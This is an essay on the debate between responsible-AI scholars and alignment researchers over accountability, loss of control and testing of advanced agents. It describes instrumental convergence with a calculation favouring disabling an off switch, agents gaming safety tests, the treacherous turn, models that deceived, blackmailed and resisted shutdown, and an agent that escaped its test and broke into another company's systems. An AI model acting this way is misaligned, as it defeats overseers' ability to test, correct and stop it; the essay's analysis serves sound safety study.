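# How alignment researchers answer the responsible-AI critique, and proposals to reconcile the two

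## What responsible-AI scholars object to in the alignment agenda

Responsible AI and AI alignment are two schools of thought about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Responsible-AI scholars think AI governance should centre on the responsibility of the people and institutions that design, deploy and use AI. Alignment researchers work on making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Many of them took up that work because they fear a loss of control, in which the people in charge of an AI system can no longer correct or stop it. Journalists and academics usually call the first camp "AI ethics" and the second "AI safety", but the labels don't fit well. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that concern for people in the distant future is itself an ethical position, and that a biased policing tool is a safety matter for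 anyone the police use it on. The camps also overlap, and each has internal disagreements.

Both sides use a few more terms. The developer is the organisation that trains a model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system is a deployer, and a company that trains a chatbot and runs it for the public is both. Accountability is a duty to explain and answer for an outcome to someone who can impose consequences. Liability is narrower. It is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and a firm can settle a claim without explaining anything. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Will superstupidity be as dangerous as superintelligence* counts the curtailing of human agency and choice as an existential risk, even if everyone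 survives.

Virginia Dignum has given one of the fullest statements of the critique of alignment. She is professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, has worked on AI since the 1980s, and has advised the European Commission and the United Nations, according to The Nation's *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?* (2026). In *Responsible Autonomy* (2017) she proposed that designers ground AI systems on the principles of accountability, responsibility and transparency. Her textbook, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019), develops these principles at length and also covers whether AI systems can be ethical at all. She concedes there that "responsible AI" means different things to different people, but her own principles are fairly definite. As *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) quotes them, accountability and transparency are partly properties to build into a system,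 so that it can explain its decisions and outsiders can inspect and reproduce the mechanisms behind them. Responsibility falls on the developers and on the organisations that use AI, at every stage of development.

The two camps had been at odds for years, but most people first heard of them through two open letters in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed. According to Bristow and colleagues, other researchers who work on the harms of AI objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and overlooked the damage the industry was already doing. A much shorter statement followed in May, signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind,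 among others. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* summarizes it as urging governments to treat extinction by AI as seriously as nuclear war or pandemics.

Some of the bitterness that followed was about whose concerns were heard. Scholars who had spent their careers documenting algorithmic harm had struggled for attention and funding, and some had lost their jobs or standing for speaking up, often at companies that now invest heavily in alignment. They make four main objections to the alignment agenda.

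### Claim 1: AI is an artefact, and people choose whether and how to build it

In *The Myth of AI Inevitability*, a July 2026 podcast interview with the Carnegie Council, a nonprofit for ethics in international affairs, Dignum complains that people think about AI the way they think about the weather. They check the forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella, but don't consider that they could change anything else. This worries her most in policymakers, who then deal only with the consequences. "AI is not weather," she says, because people build it and therefore have options, the first of which is not to build it. She adds that a very small group currently makes those decisions for everybody.

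Today's prominent AI systems find statistical patterns in very large bodies of data. Dignum's alternative is to build AI from explicit rules, plans and causal relations. She considers such systems more transparent and easier to regulate, though she grants that they have problems of their own. In her lecture slides, *Responsible AI* (2026), she calls the current approach neither inevitable nor technically the best.

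Funding AI is also a choice, and public funds and pension savings that go into it cannot go into anything else. Dignum recalls Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, arguing that nobody knows how to solve the climate problem, so we should invest massively in AI and let AI solve it. In her view, this kind of story suits the people raising the money, because nobody has to defend the decision to build a technology that is coming anyway.

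Alignment researchers, at least in the stereotype that Bristow and colleagues describe, believe that geopolitics and market competition determine much of the future, beyond any individual's control. Someone who believes this will naturally ask how to make powerful AI safe. Dignum wants to ask first whether to build that kind of AI and for whose benefit. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the United States government to support an international effort. Dignum responded on her blog, *Thinking in Public*, with a post titled "Pacing is not direction".

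### Claim 2: Responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and treating the system as an agent excuses its makers

Dignum's *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains the clearest statement of the principle. She argues that organisations that build or adopt AI take on more responsibility than they had before, since they must answer both for what the system does and for their decision to use it in that setting. The machine takes on none of this responsibility, although some people imagine that it does when they hear "ethical AI". An AI system is always part of what she calls a socio-technical ecosystem, the people and institutions around the machine, and only the people in that ecosystem can be ethical or trustworthy.

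In "The AI Paradox", a January 2026 blog post announcing her new book of the same name, Dignum argues that AI systems cannot be responsible for consequences because they recognise patterns and optimise outcomes but do not understand meaning. She says that humans can and must take that responsibility, and that better technology will not close the gap, because accountability is a human capacity that engineers cannot add to a machine as a feature.

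The second half of the claim concerns the effect of talking as though the machine were responsible. By September 2026, journalists from at least five countries had asked Dignum about AI "taking control". In *No, AI will not kill us all*, Dignum (2026) called headlines about this irresponsible, saying that they suggest a will that does not exist and turn attention from the responsible people "towards something that no one can hold to account".

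She argues that an AI agent, a program that takes actions as well as producing text, can hack a server or acquire resources only if people grant it computing power, energy, money and access rights. She concludes that "Agents do not escape." An agent optimises for a goal that its builders gave it, and if they set no limits on how it may reach that goal, it will follow the goal blindly. She compares the result to King Midas, whose touch turned his food and his family to gold. In her view, a company that deploys an agent with broad permissions and no oversight has failed at governance, and it should not describe the outcome as an emergent property of the technology. She favours ordinary regulation, like the law that limits a car capable of 300 km/h to 30 km/h in front of a school.

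Alignment researchers use the Midas story to show how hard it is to state a goal completely, while Dignum reads it as a story about people who left out the limits. She notes that computer scientists have studied how to bound the behaviour of autonomous software for three decades. Responsible-AI philosophers ask for meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to relevant human reasons and that its acts be traceable to a person who understands the system.

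Other scholars make the same charge in harsher terms. Kate Crawford, who studies the politics of AI, speaks of "accountability laundering", in which no one takes responsibility for a decision once it has passed through a machine. Fortune (2026) reports the phrase in an article on AI-assisted bombing. Crawford wants "accountability forensics", systems that trace where people made the decisions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) direct the charge at alignment research itself. They argue that describing misaligned AI as a threat to human survival helps developers and deployers evade accountability, an argument they take from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. They attribute AI accidents to basic decisions about design, data and computing resources, and consider it misleading to present them as surprising behaviour that emerged from the model.

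### Claim 3: Superintelligence scenarios are speculative and draw attention from present harm

Superintelligence usually means an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. New Humanist traces the fear of it to two ideas. One is misalignment, which means that the system's goals may differ from ours. The other is instrumental convergence, which means that whatever its goal, the system will do better at it by gathering resources and removing obstacles, and people could be both. Those who share the fear often estimate the risk. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that superintelligence, if achieved, would cause extinction or permanent human disempowerment within a hundred years. Hinton has said 10 per cent within thirty years unless governments regulate AI strongly. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something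 going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent.

Critics object first to alignment researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Bristow and colleagues report complaints that these researchers assign probabilities without evidence, do not explain how AI would cause a catastrophe, and rely on faulty analogies with nuclear weapons. These objections reflect a disagreement about the technology itself, since the critics regard much of what alignment researchers assume about its capabilities as hype.

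Dignum has stated her view more strongly in some places than in others. In the January post she was "skeptical that superintelligent machines are the most urgent threat we face", which allows that they may pose some threat. She wrote that the real risk is people abdicating responsibility by treating AI as an autonomous decision-maker. The title of her September post is much less guarded.

Dignum also has a conceptual objection that does not depend on any forecast. Companies say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many people define as a system more intelligent than any one person. Dignum told the Carnegie Council that AGI already exists by that definition, because two people working together are more intelligent than either alone, and a society that cooperates well is more intelligent still. In her view, the industry imagines a solitary machine that no longer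 needs anyone, "this kind of artificial god". Her book *The AI Paradox* (2026) has a chapter on what she calls the superintelligence paradox. Its main idea, as quoted in The Nation, is that the more people chase AGI, the more they discover that "true superintelligence lies in human cooperation". She thinks climate change, inequality and the erosion of democracy persist because governance and collective will are lacking, and that more intelligence would not supply either.

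Part of the complaint about attention is that some people get left out. Dignum welcomed the papal encyclical on AI of May 2026 as important but regretted that Anthropic had a part in preparing it while civil society, people whom AI already harms, and the poorly visible workers who label its data had very little. She also said that someone in Gaza, Ethiopia or Nigeria has more central problems than AI of any kind. Scholars of AI ethics also argue that concern about existential risk has drawn away regulators, funders and students who would otherwise deal with discrimination or the treatment of workers. Alignment researchers sometimes dispute that any such imbalance exists, and experimenters have since tested whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out concern for present harm.

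### Claim 4: Alignment treats as technical a question about whose values count

Critics say that alignment researchers have mostly skipped the question of what a system should be aligned with and gone straight to the engineering. A developer could align a system with its users' instructions, preferences, interests or considered values. These can conflict, and people also disagree with one another.

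Smart and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, reviewed 94 papers that treated values as a central concern and found that most did not define values. To select them, they started with four heavily cited papers on training models to suit human preferences or instructions, then searched 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They scored each of the 94 against a set of questions drawn from philosophy and the social sciences. They had assumed that a paper on value alignment would define values, and added a question about it only after a first pass showed how few did. The choice of starting papers will tilt the sample towards preference training, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of alignment research.

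These papers use preferences in place of values. In the standard method, people say which of a model's answers they prefer. Developers turn those choices into a reward function, a formula that scores outputs, and adjust the model until its outputs score highly. The method rests on an idea from economics, that what people value can be inferred from what they choose. Smart and colleagues object that it reduces complex, culturally situated ideas to a choice between two options, and that it treats people's preferences as uniform and unchanging. They worry more about a newer practice, in which developers replace the human judges with other language models. People who disagree with the values in a model then have fewer ways to contest them.

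They also cite an argument by Arvan (2024) that alignment is impossible in principle. Arvan reasons that any record of a model's good behaviour is finite, and infinitely many patterns of behaviour fit that record but later diverge from good behaviour. A model that looks aligned is therefore always far more likely to be following one of those patterns than to be aligned. Most critics rely on weaker claims. Dignum, for example, argues that "Justice is not a statistical property". Engineers can reduce the bias they measure in a system, she argues, and still produce unjust results if they ignore the history of the people it is used to judge. She considers deciding what is fair a moral and political task.

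She thinks the field's picture of a good decision is parochial. In the slides for a 2025 lecture, *AI: Responsibility in a Changing World*, she lists optimisation, efficiency, rationality, agency and autonomy as stereotypes of the Global North. She notes that real people pursue goals that seem incompatible and hold inconsistent beliefs. She also cites a Mozilla report which found that half of datasets are connected to twelve institutions. Bristow and colleagues report that critics similarly describe the field's researchers as mostly highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds, and so poorly placed to speak for humanity.

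Governments already rely on companies' answers to this question. The European Parliament uses Anthropic's models to make its archives more accessible. According to Smart and colleagues, it chose them because Anthropic claimed that its training method produces value-aligned systems. Nobody had independently evaluated that claim.

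## The reply that accountability cannot govern systems beyond human control

Alignment researchers can agree with Dignum about who is to blame for a dangerous AI system and still doubt that holding them accountable will stop it. A court can fine a company or jail its directors, but neither penalty would stop a system the company can no longer switch off. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate subcommittee that he had spent the past decade researching how people can keep power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than they are, a problem that accountability doesn't obviously solve.

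### The argument in premises

Alignment researchers rarely set out the whole argument in one place. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Accountability prevents a harm only if someone can foresee the harmful act, detect it, attribute it to a person or organisation, and correct it in time.
2. Developers may build AI systems that plan better than people do and pursue goals that nobody intended.
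3. Such a system would have reason to hide its goal and to stop people from correcting it.
4. If it succeeded, at least one of the conditions in premise 1 would fail, possibly for good.
5. Therefore, people cannot rely on accountability alone to prevent the harm.

Premise 1 describes how accountability works in most industries. After an airliner crashes, investigators find the cause, the regulator orders a repair, and later flights are safer. Accountability also works by deterrence. The owner of a fierce dog builds a fence because he knows he will have to pay for any bites, even if he can't foresee a particular one. But deterrence prevents harm only if the precaution works. Häggström (2024) observes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that the leading AI laboratories want to solve the alignment problem, but nobody has presented a convincing plan for it. A developer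 in that position may fear the penalty and still not know which precaution to take. It might also be unable to pay for a harm of this size, which weakens the deterrent.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, defends premise 2 partly from biology. Evolution produced human intelligence by a crude local search, and he thinks it would be bizarre if that search had found the best possible design. Engineers can borrow evolution's methods and also study the brain. He is less sure when machines will surpass people at the skills needed to take over the world, but he considers it reckless to assume this is decades away. The poor state of robotics doesn't reassure him, because a system that only produces text can still get people to act for it by deceiving or persuading them. He saw early signs of this in tests of GPT-4, one involving a CAPTCHA and another insider trading, though he calls them isolated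 and relatively harmless.

Developers cannot foresee what a system will do if they do not know what goal it has. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, explain that systems can acquire unintended goals because the training reward usually leaves out part of what developers want and the training data never covers every situation. A system can therefore behave well throughout training and then pursue something else in a situation that training did not include. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, add that the most advanced models have shown abilities that were hard to predict, and that developers still understand little of how their models work.

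Detection fails if the system behaves differently when people are watching. Häggström describes what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn", in which an AI hides its goals or abilities until it is strong enough to overpower anyone who objects. Software can also go undetected without deliberate deception. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors point out that computer worms have long been able to spread and avoid detection.

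Attribution is the condition least likely to fail, since investigators can usually find out who trained a model and who deployed it. But they may find that nobody did anything wrong. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work independently and behave sensibly, but whose results become dangerous when combined. AI systems may also do part of the research. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions for blame because nobody could foresee or control the system's act. A legislature could formally close the gap by declaring the developer responsible anyway, but this would only establish whom to punish and would not make the system easier to stop.

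Correction works only if people can act quickly enough and the harm leaves something to correct. An agent that writes code and sends messages can take thousands of steps while a reviewer is reading the first few. Watching a system closely also doesn't guarantee that people can stop it, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists human oversight and interruptibility as separate principles. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how an agent that modifies itself could be under control today while altering the part of itself that learns, so that later corrections no longer work. If the harm is extinction, no one is left to learn from it. Swoboda and colleagues think humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a dangerous superintelligence.

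### Why most goals give a reason to avoid shutdown

None of this would matter much if a system with the wrong goal let people fix it. Philosophers distinguish a final goal, which a system pursues for its own sake, from an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it helps with the final one. Premise 3 depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal. These include gathering resources, removing obstacles, staying in operation, becoming more capable and keeping the final goal unchanged. Keeping the goal unchanged helps because a system whose goal people have replaced will no longer work towards the old one.

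A small calculation shows why. Suppose a system earns one point for each day it works on its task and plans over 1,000 days. Every night there is a 1 per cent chance that its operators switch it off permanently. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect about 100 points in total. If it spends the first ten days disabling the switch, earning nothing, it can expect about 900. The totals are the same whether the task is curing a disease or making paperclips. Dignum objects to talk of an AI's will, but this system would disable the switch without a will or a fear of death, as long as it picks the plan with the higher expected score.

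If the same system plans only three days ahead, it can expect almost three points if it does its work and none if it starts by working on the switch. So it is mainly systems that plan far ahead that have an incentive to resist shutdown.

Some critics think a truly intelligent machine would know not to harm people. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who doubts the risk, said in an interview that she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a sufficiently intelligent AI should be able to work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that they confuse facts with values. A machine might know that people consider killing wrong, but this knowledge need not change what it is trying to maximise. He relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final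 goal is compatible with any level of intelligence.

The reply seems right, but it shows only that an intelligent system could have a terrible goal. How likely developers are to produce such a system depends on how they train it. Häggström concedes that the framework is not "written in stone the way a mathematical theorem is". A system may also have a reason to avoid shutdown and still not avoid it. It has to know that the switch exists and have some way of reaching it, and training may have given it other aims that count against doing so. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) cites experiments in which models deceived people, resorted to blackmail, guarded their goals and resisted shutdown, and attributes these behaviours to ordinary training methods. These results make premise 3 more credible, though a model that resists shutdown in an experiment may be unable to prevent it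 elsewhere.

### Cohen and colleagues on systems that nobody can safely test

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2024) turn the argument into a proposal for regulation. The article is about long-term planning agents. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

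Their main example is a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where reward is a signal of how well it is doing. Whoever provides the reward can also withhold it, so an advanced agent has a strong incentive to remove people's control over the reward if it ever has the opportunity.

Michael Cohen, a researcher at Berkeley, explained the reasoning on the Center for AI Policy Podcast in September 2024. It draws on an earlier paper of his, which makes several assumptions about the agent:

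- It forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
- It acts rationally under uncertainty, and gathers information when the information is worth more than it costs.
- It does not rule out in advance that it could get high reward by interfering with the way reward reaches it.
- Experimenting with that channel is not extremely costly.
- Some course of action exists that would let it take over human infrastructure.

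Cohen argues that, under these assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take over, set its own reward to the maximum, and then try to prevent anyone from interrupting it. The chance of interruption never falls to zero, so the agent can always benefit from using more energy to protect itself. Human extinction would be a likely side effect. Cohen doesn't say that all AI systems meet these assumptions, or that developers will inevitably build one that does.

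Governments have mostly relied on safety testing, but Cohen and his co-authors think it will fail for these agents. To find out whether an agent would escape human control if it could, testers can give it a real opportunity, but then it may escape. They can instead give it a fake opportunity in a sealed environment, where its actions do not have the effects it expects, but this works only if the agent does not notice. An agent that realises it is being tested has a strong reason to pass, because its developers will release it only if it does. *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), a press release about the article, describes testing such agents as likely to be "either dangerous or uninformative".

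Cohen expects the fake opportunity to work for some time. Researchers could publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that it catches the best agents available, but he thinks those papers would predictably be irrelevant to the first agent that recognizes the trick.

This claim is narrower than Arvan's claim that alignment is impossible in principle. It applies only to tests of behaviour, and only to agents that can recognise the test and have a motive to pass it. Someone who could read an agent's goals directly from its internal workings would not need to trick it, although Swoboda and colleagues warn that current methods for doing this sometimes yield plausible but misleading interpretations. A failed test is still informative because it reveals a danger that developers can act on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reached a similar view in a December 2024 report,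 which concluded that AI evaluations can establish that a model has at least a certain level of ability but cannot ensure safety by themselves.

Cohen and colleagues therefore want governments to ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and require reporting. Deciding which agents are sufficiently capable is hard because testing them directly would be unsafe. On the podcast, Cohen suggested that regulators list the abilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimate the resources and kind of training that would produce them. The total computation used in training could serve as a rough proxy. He mentioned thresholds from "10 to the 20 something" to "10 to the 30 something" operations, without committing to a number.

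The proposal would exempt agents below the threshold and systems that only imitate people. Cohen thinks these imitators will not act with much more skill than the people they imitate, however much computation goes into the imitation. Chatbots are harder to classify. Cohen called the models of 2024 an "unholy hybrid" because they were technically reinforcement learners but got most of their strength from imitating human text. Under his proposal, it would matter how much of a model's ability came from each kind of training.

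Cohen admits that the rule would stop some harmless systems. He would relax it once researchers can show that a capable planner is safe, but he does not think governments can wait for that. For other countries, he suggests restricting their access to the necessary hardware or signing verifiable treaties. If a prohibition is politically impossible for now, he would welcome more openness about companies' safety tests.

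A prohibition on this scale needs strong evidence. According to the press release, the prohibition's proponents did not believe in 2024 that existing systems had existentially dangerous capabilities, and they found it very difficult to predict when any would. Two years later, AI companies disclosed that agents under evaluation had broken into other organisations' systems. The case for acting early is that, if the testing problem is real, regulators who wait for a clear demonstration of danger may get one only from an agent they cannot stop.

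Alignment researchers have also looked for ways to get useful work from AI without building such an agent. Cohen has proposed Boxed Myopic AI, in which a person works with the agent in a sealed room and the agent's reward covers only the current session. Opening the door ends the session, so nothing that happens outside can affect the reward. The agent might understand the outside world very well and still have no reason to influence it. Cohen grants that this would be inconvenient for some commercial uses, and a company in a hurry would probably prefer an unboxed agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the danger to unchecked agency and suggests a non-agentic "Scientist AI" as a safer path.

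Some researchers outside alignment also want to forbid certain agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Hugging Face, starts from the ethical values at stake when people use agents. It concludes that the more control a user gives up to an agent, the more risks people face. The paper draws the line at full autonomy, while Cohen and colleagues draw it at the ability to plan.

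### The debate between Häggström and Dignum

Häggström debated Dignum on a panel in October 2023 and wrote about it in a blog post, "Debating AI takeover with Virginia Dignum". In an essay the following year, he complains that AI ethicists rarely explain why the arguments for existential risk are wrong, and that when they try, their counterarguments "tend to disintegrate upon closer inspection". He cites the debate with Dignum as a typical example.

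This is one debater's opinion of his opponent, so it is weak evidence. Häggström also infers that AI ethicists probably have no strong arguments and speculates about the psychology behind their position, but a pattern he has noticed himself is thin support for either. Dignum does make an argument in her 2026 writing, that agents can do only what people give them the means to do. Häggström's verdict on a 2023 panel doesn't settle whether she is right.

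### "Just unplug it"

Swoboda and colleagues examine an argument similar to Dignum's, which they call "checkpoints for intervention". They took it from popular media and put it into formal premises, without attributing the whole argument to anyone. According to this argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several points at which they could have stopped it. People would have to build it, then give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the entire economy, and give it access to weapons of mass destruction. Even then, they could still turn it off.

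Its defenders emphasise different safeguards. The psychologist Steven Pinker says the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and three co-authors argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and computer chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, and so would want to preserve humanity. Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice an AI wiping them out and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he had malicious users in mind.

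Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists, because it could earn money on financial markets, hack into facilities, and manipulate people into helping. It would expect someone to try to switch it off and could copy itself to other networks beforehand.

Much of this reply follows from the definition of superintelligence, because a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything will also outperform them at keeping itself switched on. The reply applies less to systems that plan well but are not superintelligent, since the off switch may well work on them.

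Engineers build important services to keep running when individual machines fail, so there may be no single off switch. Even if a system can be shut down, somebody has to be willing to do it. If hospitals, banks and power grids depend on the system, shutting it down would do immediate damage, and the people who rely on it will want more than a suspicion of danger before they agree. Swoboda and colleagues mention that a superintelligence might create this kind of dependence deliberately, but it could just as easily develop because the product was useful.

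They consider the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence more promising. People must recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, which is difficult because new abilities can appear without warning and experts disagree. People must also cooperate to prevent it, which is difficult because companies profit from pressing ahead. No laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. (Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for that institute.) The paper concludes that if companies would not pause when the economic benefits were still limited, there is no good reason to expect them to when the stakes are highest.

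That last step is hasty, because companies that ignored a voluntary request might obey a law, and the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" have since asked for government help. Still, the failed pause shows that people can have a choice and not take it. Dignum says in her lecture slides that governing AI amounts to governing ourselves, and the proposal from Cohen and colleagues tries to do that. Neither side thinks the technology is inevitable, but they disagree about how much good the remaining checkpoints will do if people miss the early one.

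### Whether the real danger is human misuse

Another common reply is that AI becomes dangerous only in combination with the ignorance, recklessness or malice of the people who design, use and regulate it. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. On this view, we have good reasons to reduce those failings anyway, and if doing so would also prevent catastrophe, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios in which an AI takes over.

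The responsible-AI critique is clearly partly correct, since AI can cause serious harm without escaping human control. Researchers have shown that an AI system designed to find medicines could, with little effort, generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known. Swoboda and colleagues agree that people can reduce many serious risks by addressing familiar human weaknesses.

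They object to the conclusion that takeover scenarios need little attention. Their best point is that a defender of the argument can stretch "frailty" to cover every technological harm. If several careful research groups together produce something dangerous, the defender can say that failing to coordinate was a frailty. If people hand their research over to AI agents and lose track of it, the defender can call that careless delegation. But if every harm counts as the result of human frailty, the advice to reduce frailty no longer tells anyone what to do. To make it useful, someone has to specify which failings matter for a given danger. For an agent that hides its goals, this means studying how such an agent would behave, which is the research that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

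The paper's list of frailties in design includes "failure to ensure value alignment". On that definition, alignment research is one way of reducing human frailty, so the two programmes are compatible. The paper also expresses doubt that people can overcome their limitations enough to monitor a system far more capable than they are. This reply is less persuasive, since alignment researchers would have the same limitations.

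### What the premises prove

If the four premises hold, accountability is insufficient for one class of systems, those capable enough to defeat correction and with a goal that gives them reason to. It may still be useful even there. Cohen and colleagues' prohibition would work only if a government could find out who was building a long-term planning agent, demand reports from them, and punish those who went ahead. These are accountability measures for developers, whom the law can still reach before the agent exists.

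The premises also prove nothing about a biased hiring tool or a faulty diagnostic system, which its operators can inspect and switch off. The people harmed by such a system need someone who is accountable for it.

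## The rejoinder that losing control is a failure of the people who build

The control argument is about the moment when an AI system stops obeying. Responsible-AI scholars can answer that before a system can escape control, somebody has to train it, connect it to other machines and leave it running. If those people had reason to think it might escape, going ahead was itself the dangerous act, and governments can regulate that act because people are still in charge when it happens.

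This answer gets stronger as the alignment researchers' case does. If Cohen and his co-authors are right that nobody can safely test an advanced planning agent, a company that builds one anyway can't say afterwards that the outcome surprised it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a drunk driver who causes a serious accident. He may have been unable to control the car, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

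### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that the makers of learning machines, unlike the drunk driver, often cannot foresee the kind of accident they will cause. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which lists what the machine will do. Whoever switches the machine on accepts responsibility for those things. Even a candle has an implicit manual. If a man burns his house down with one, he is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

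No manual can do this for a machine that changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias describes programmers losing control gradually. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every line and can find any error. Nobody can read what a neural network has learned, so people have to infer it from the network's behaviour. A system based on reinforcement learning may keep learning during use, and its maker has to permit mistakes because the system learns from them. An autonomous agent may also act where its maker cannot see it.

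One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible, and he calls cases like this the responsibility gap.

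Matthias thought society could either give up such machines or live with the responsibility gap. He dismissed the first option as "not a realistic option", since traffic control, medical diagnosis and planetary exploration all need programs that learn. Responsible-AI scholars can attack this step. Matthias grants in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer kind of lift to sell. For someone like Dignum it is the main point, because whoever sells a machine that learns in use knows that its behaviour will be partly unpredictable and can ask how bad the worst result would be.

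Matthias's dismissal is reasonable for the lift, where the worst result is an expensive delay. He notes that society already uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. That reasoning doesn't apply to a system that might permanently defeat its operators. Nobody could spread that loss, and none of his four main examples involves anything like it.

### Duties before the act and blame after it

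Some of the disagreement comes from the different senses of "responsible". Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, borrow four from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility is being a cause of something. Role-responsibility is having the tasks and duties that come with a position. The third sense is liability to legal sanction. The fourth, moral responsibility, covers both being the author of an outcome and deserving blame for it. They hold that an AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but cannot have duties or deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act otherwise.

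Role-responsibility applies before anything has gone wrong, while people usually discuss liability and blame afterwards. Matthias's gap concerns blame. Even if nobody deserves blame for what the lift did on Tuesday, someone could have had a duty on Monday to limit what it could do. If she neglected that duty, she can be at fault even if she didn't foresee the particular event.

### Tracking and tracing

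Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, wanted to turn this sort of responsibility into requirements for designers. Campaigners and diplomats had agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, but nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Having a person in the loop is not enough, because a soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. Nor does control have to be direct, since a person can control a system from far away or through decisions made long beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

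Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would have changed if the reasons or facts had been different. A program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies failed to do this. It seemed to work perfectly, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

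Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it might have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. It isn't enough for different people to meet the two conditions separately. The Delft philosophers imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that duty but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap even though nobody intends any harm. Tracing helps to find a culprit after an accident, but its more important purpose is to make sure beforehand that someone is able and motivated to prevent it.

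A system that meets both conditions can still be used for evil. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, and is clearly culpable because of that control.

### An agent that broke out of its test

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an agent that exceeded its task during an internal test at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit software weaknesses, so it instructed the agent to pursue advanced attacks and made the underlying model less likely to refuse. The agent got out of the test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. It was still looking for solutions to the benchmark when it broke into the live systems of Hugging Face. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, taken without a person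 directing each step.

The agent failed the tracking condition. The testers wanted to measure hacking ability, which gave the agent no reason to attack a real company. An agent that tracked their reasons would have stopped at the limits of the test. In one respect this was worse than the husky failure, because the image classifier had no information that snow was irrelevant. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which called it a "misalignment incident". One agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", observed that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it, and concluded that it should continue. If those words reflect how it chose its actions, it registered the testers' reason without responding to it, and tracking requires a response.

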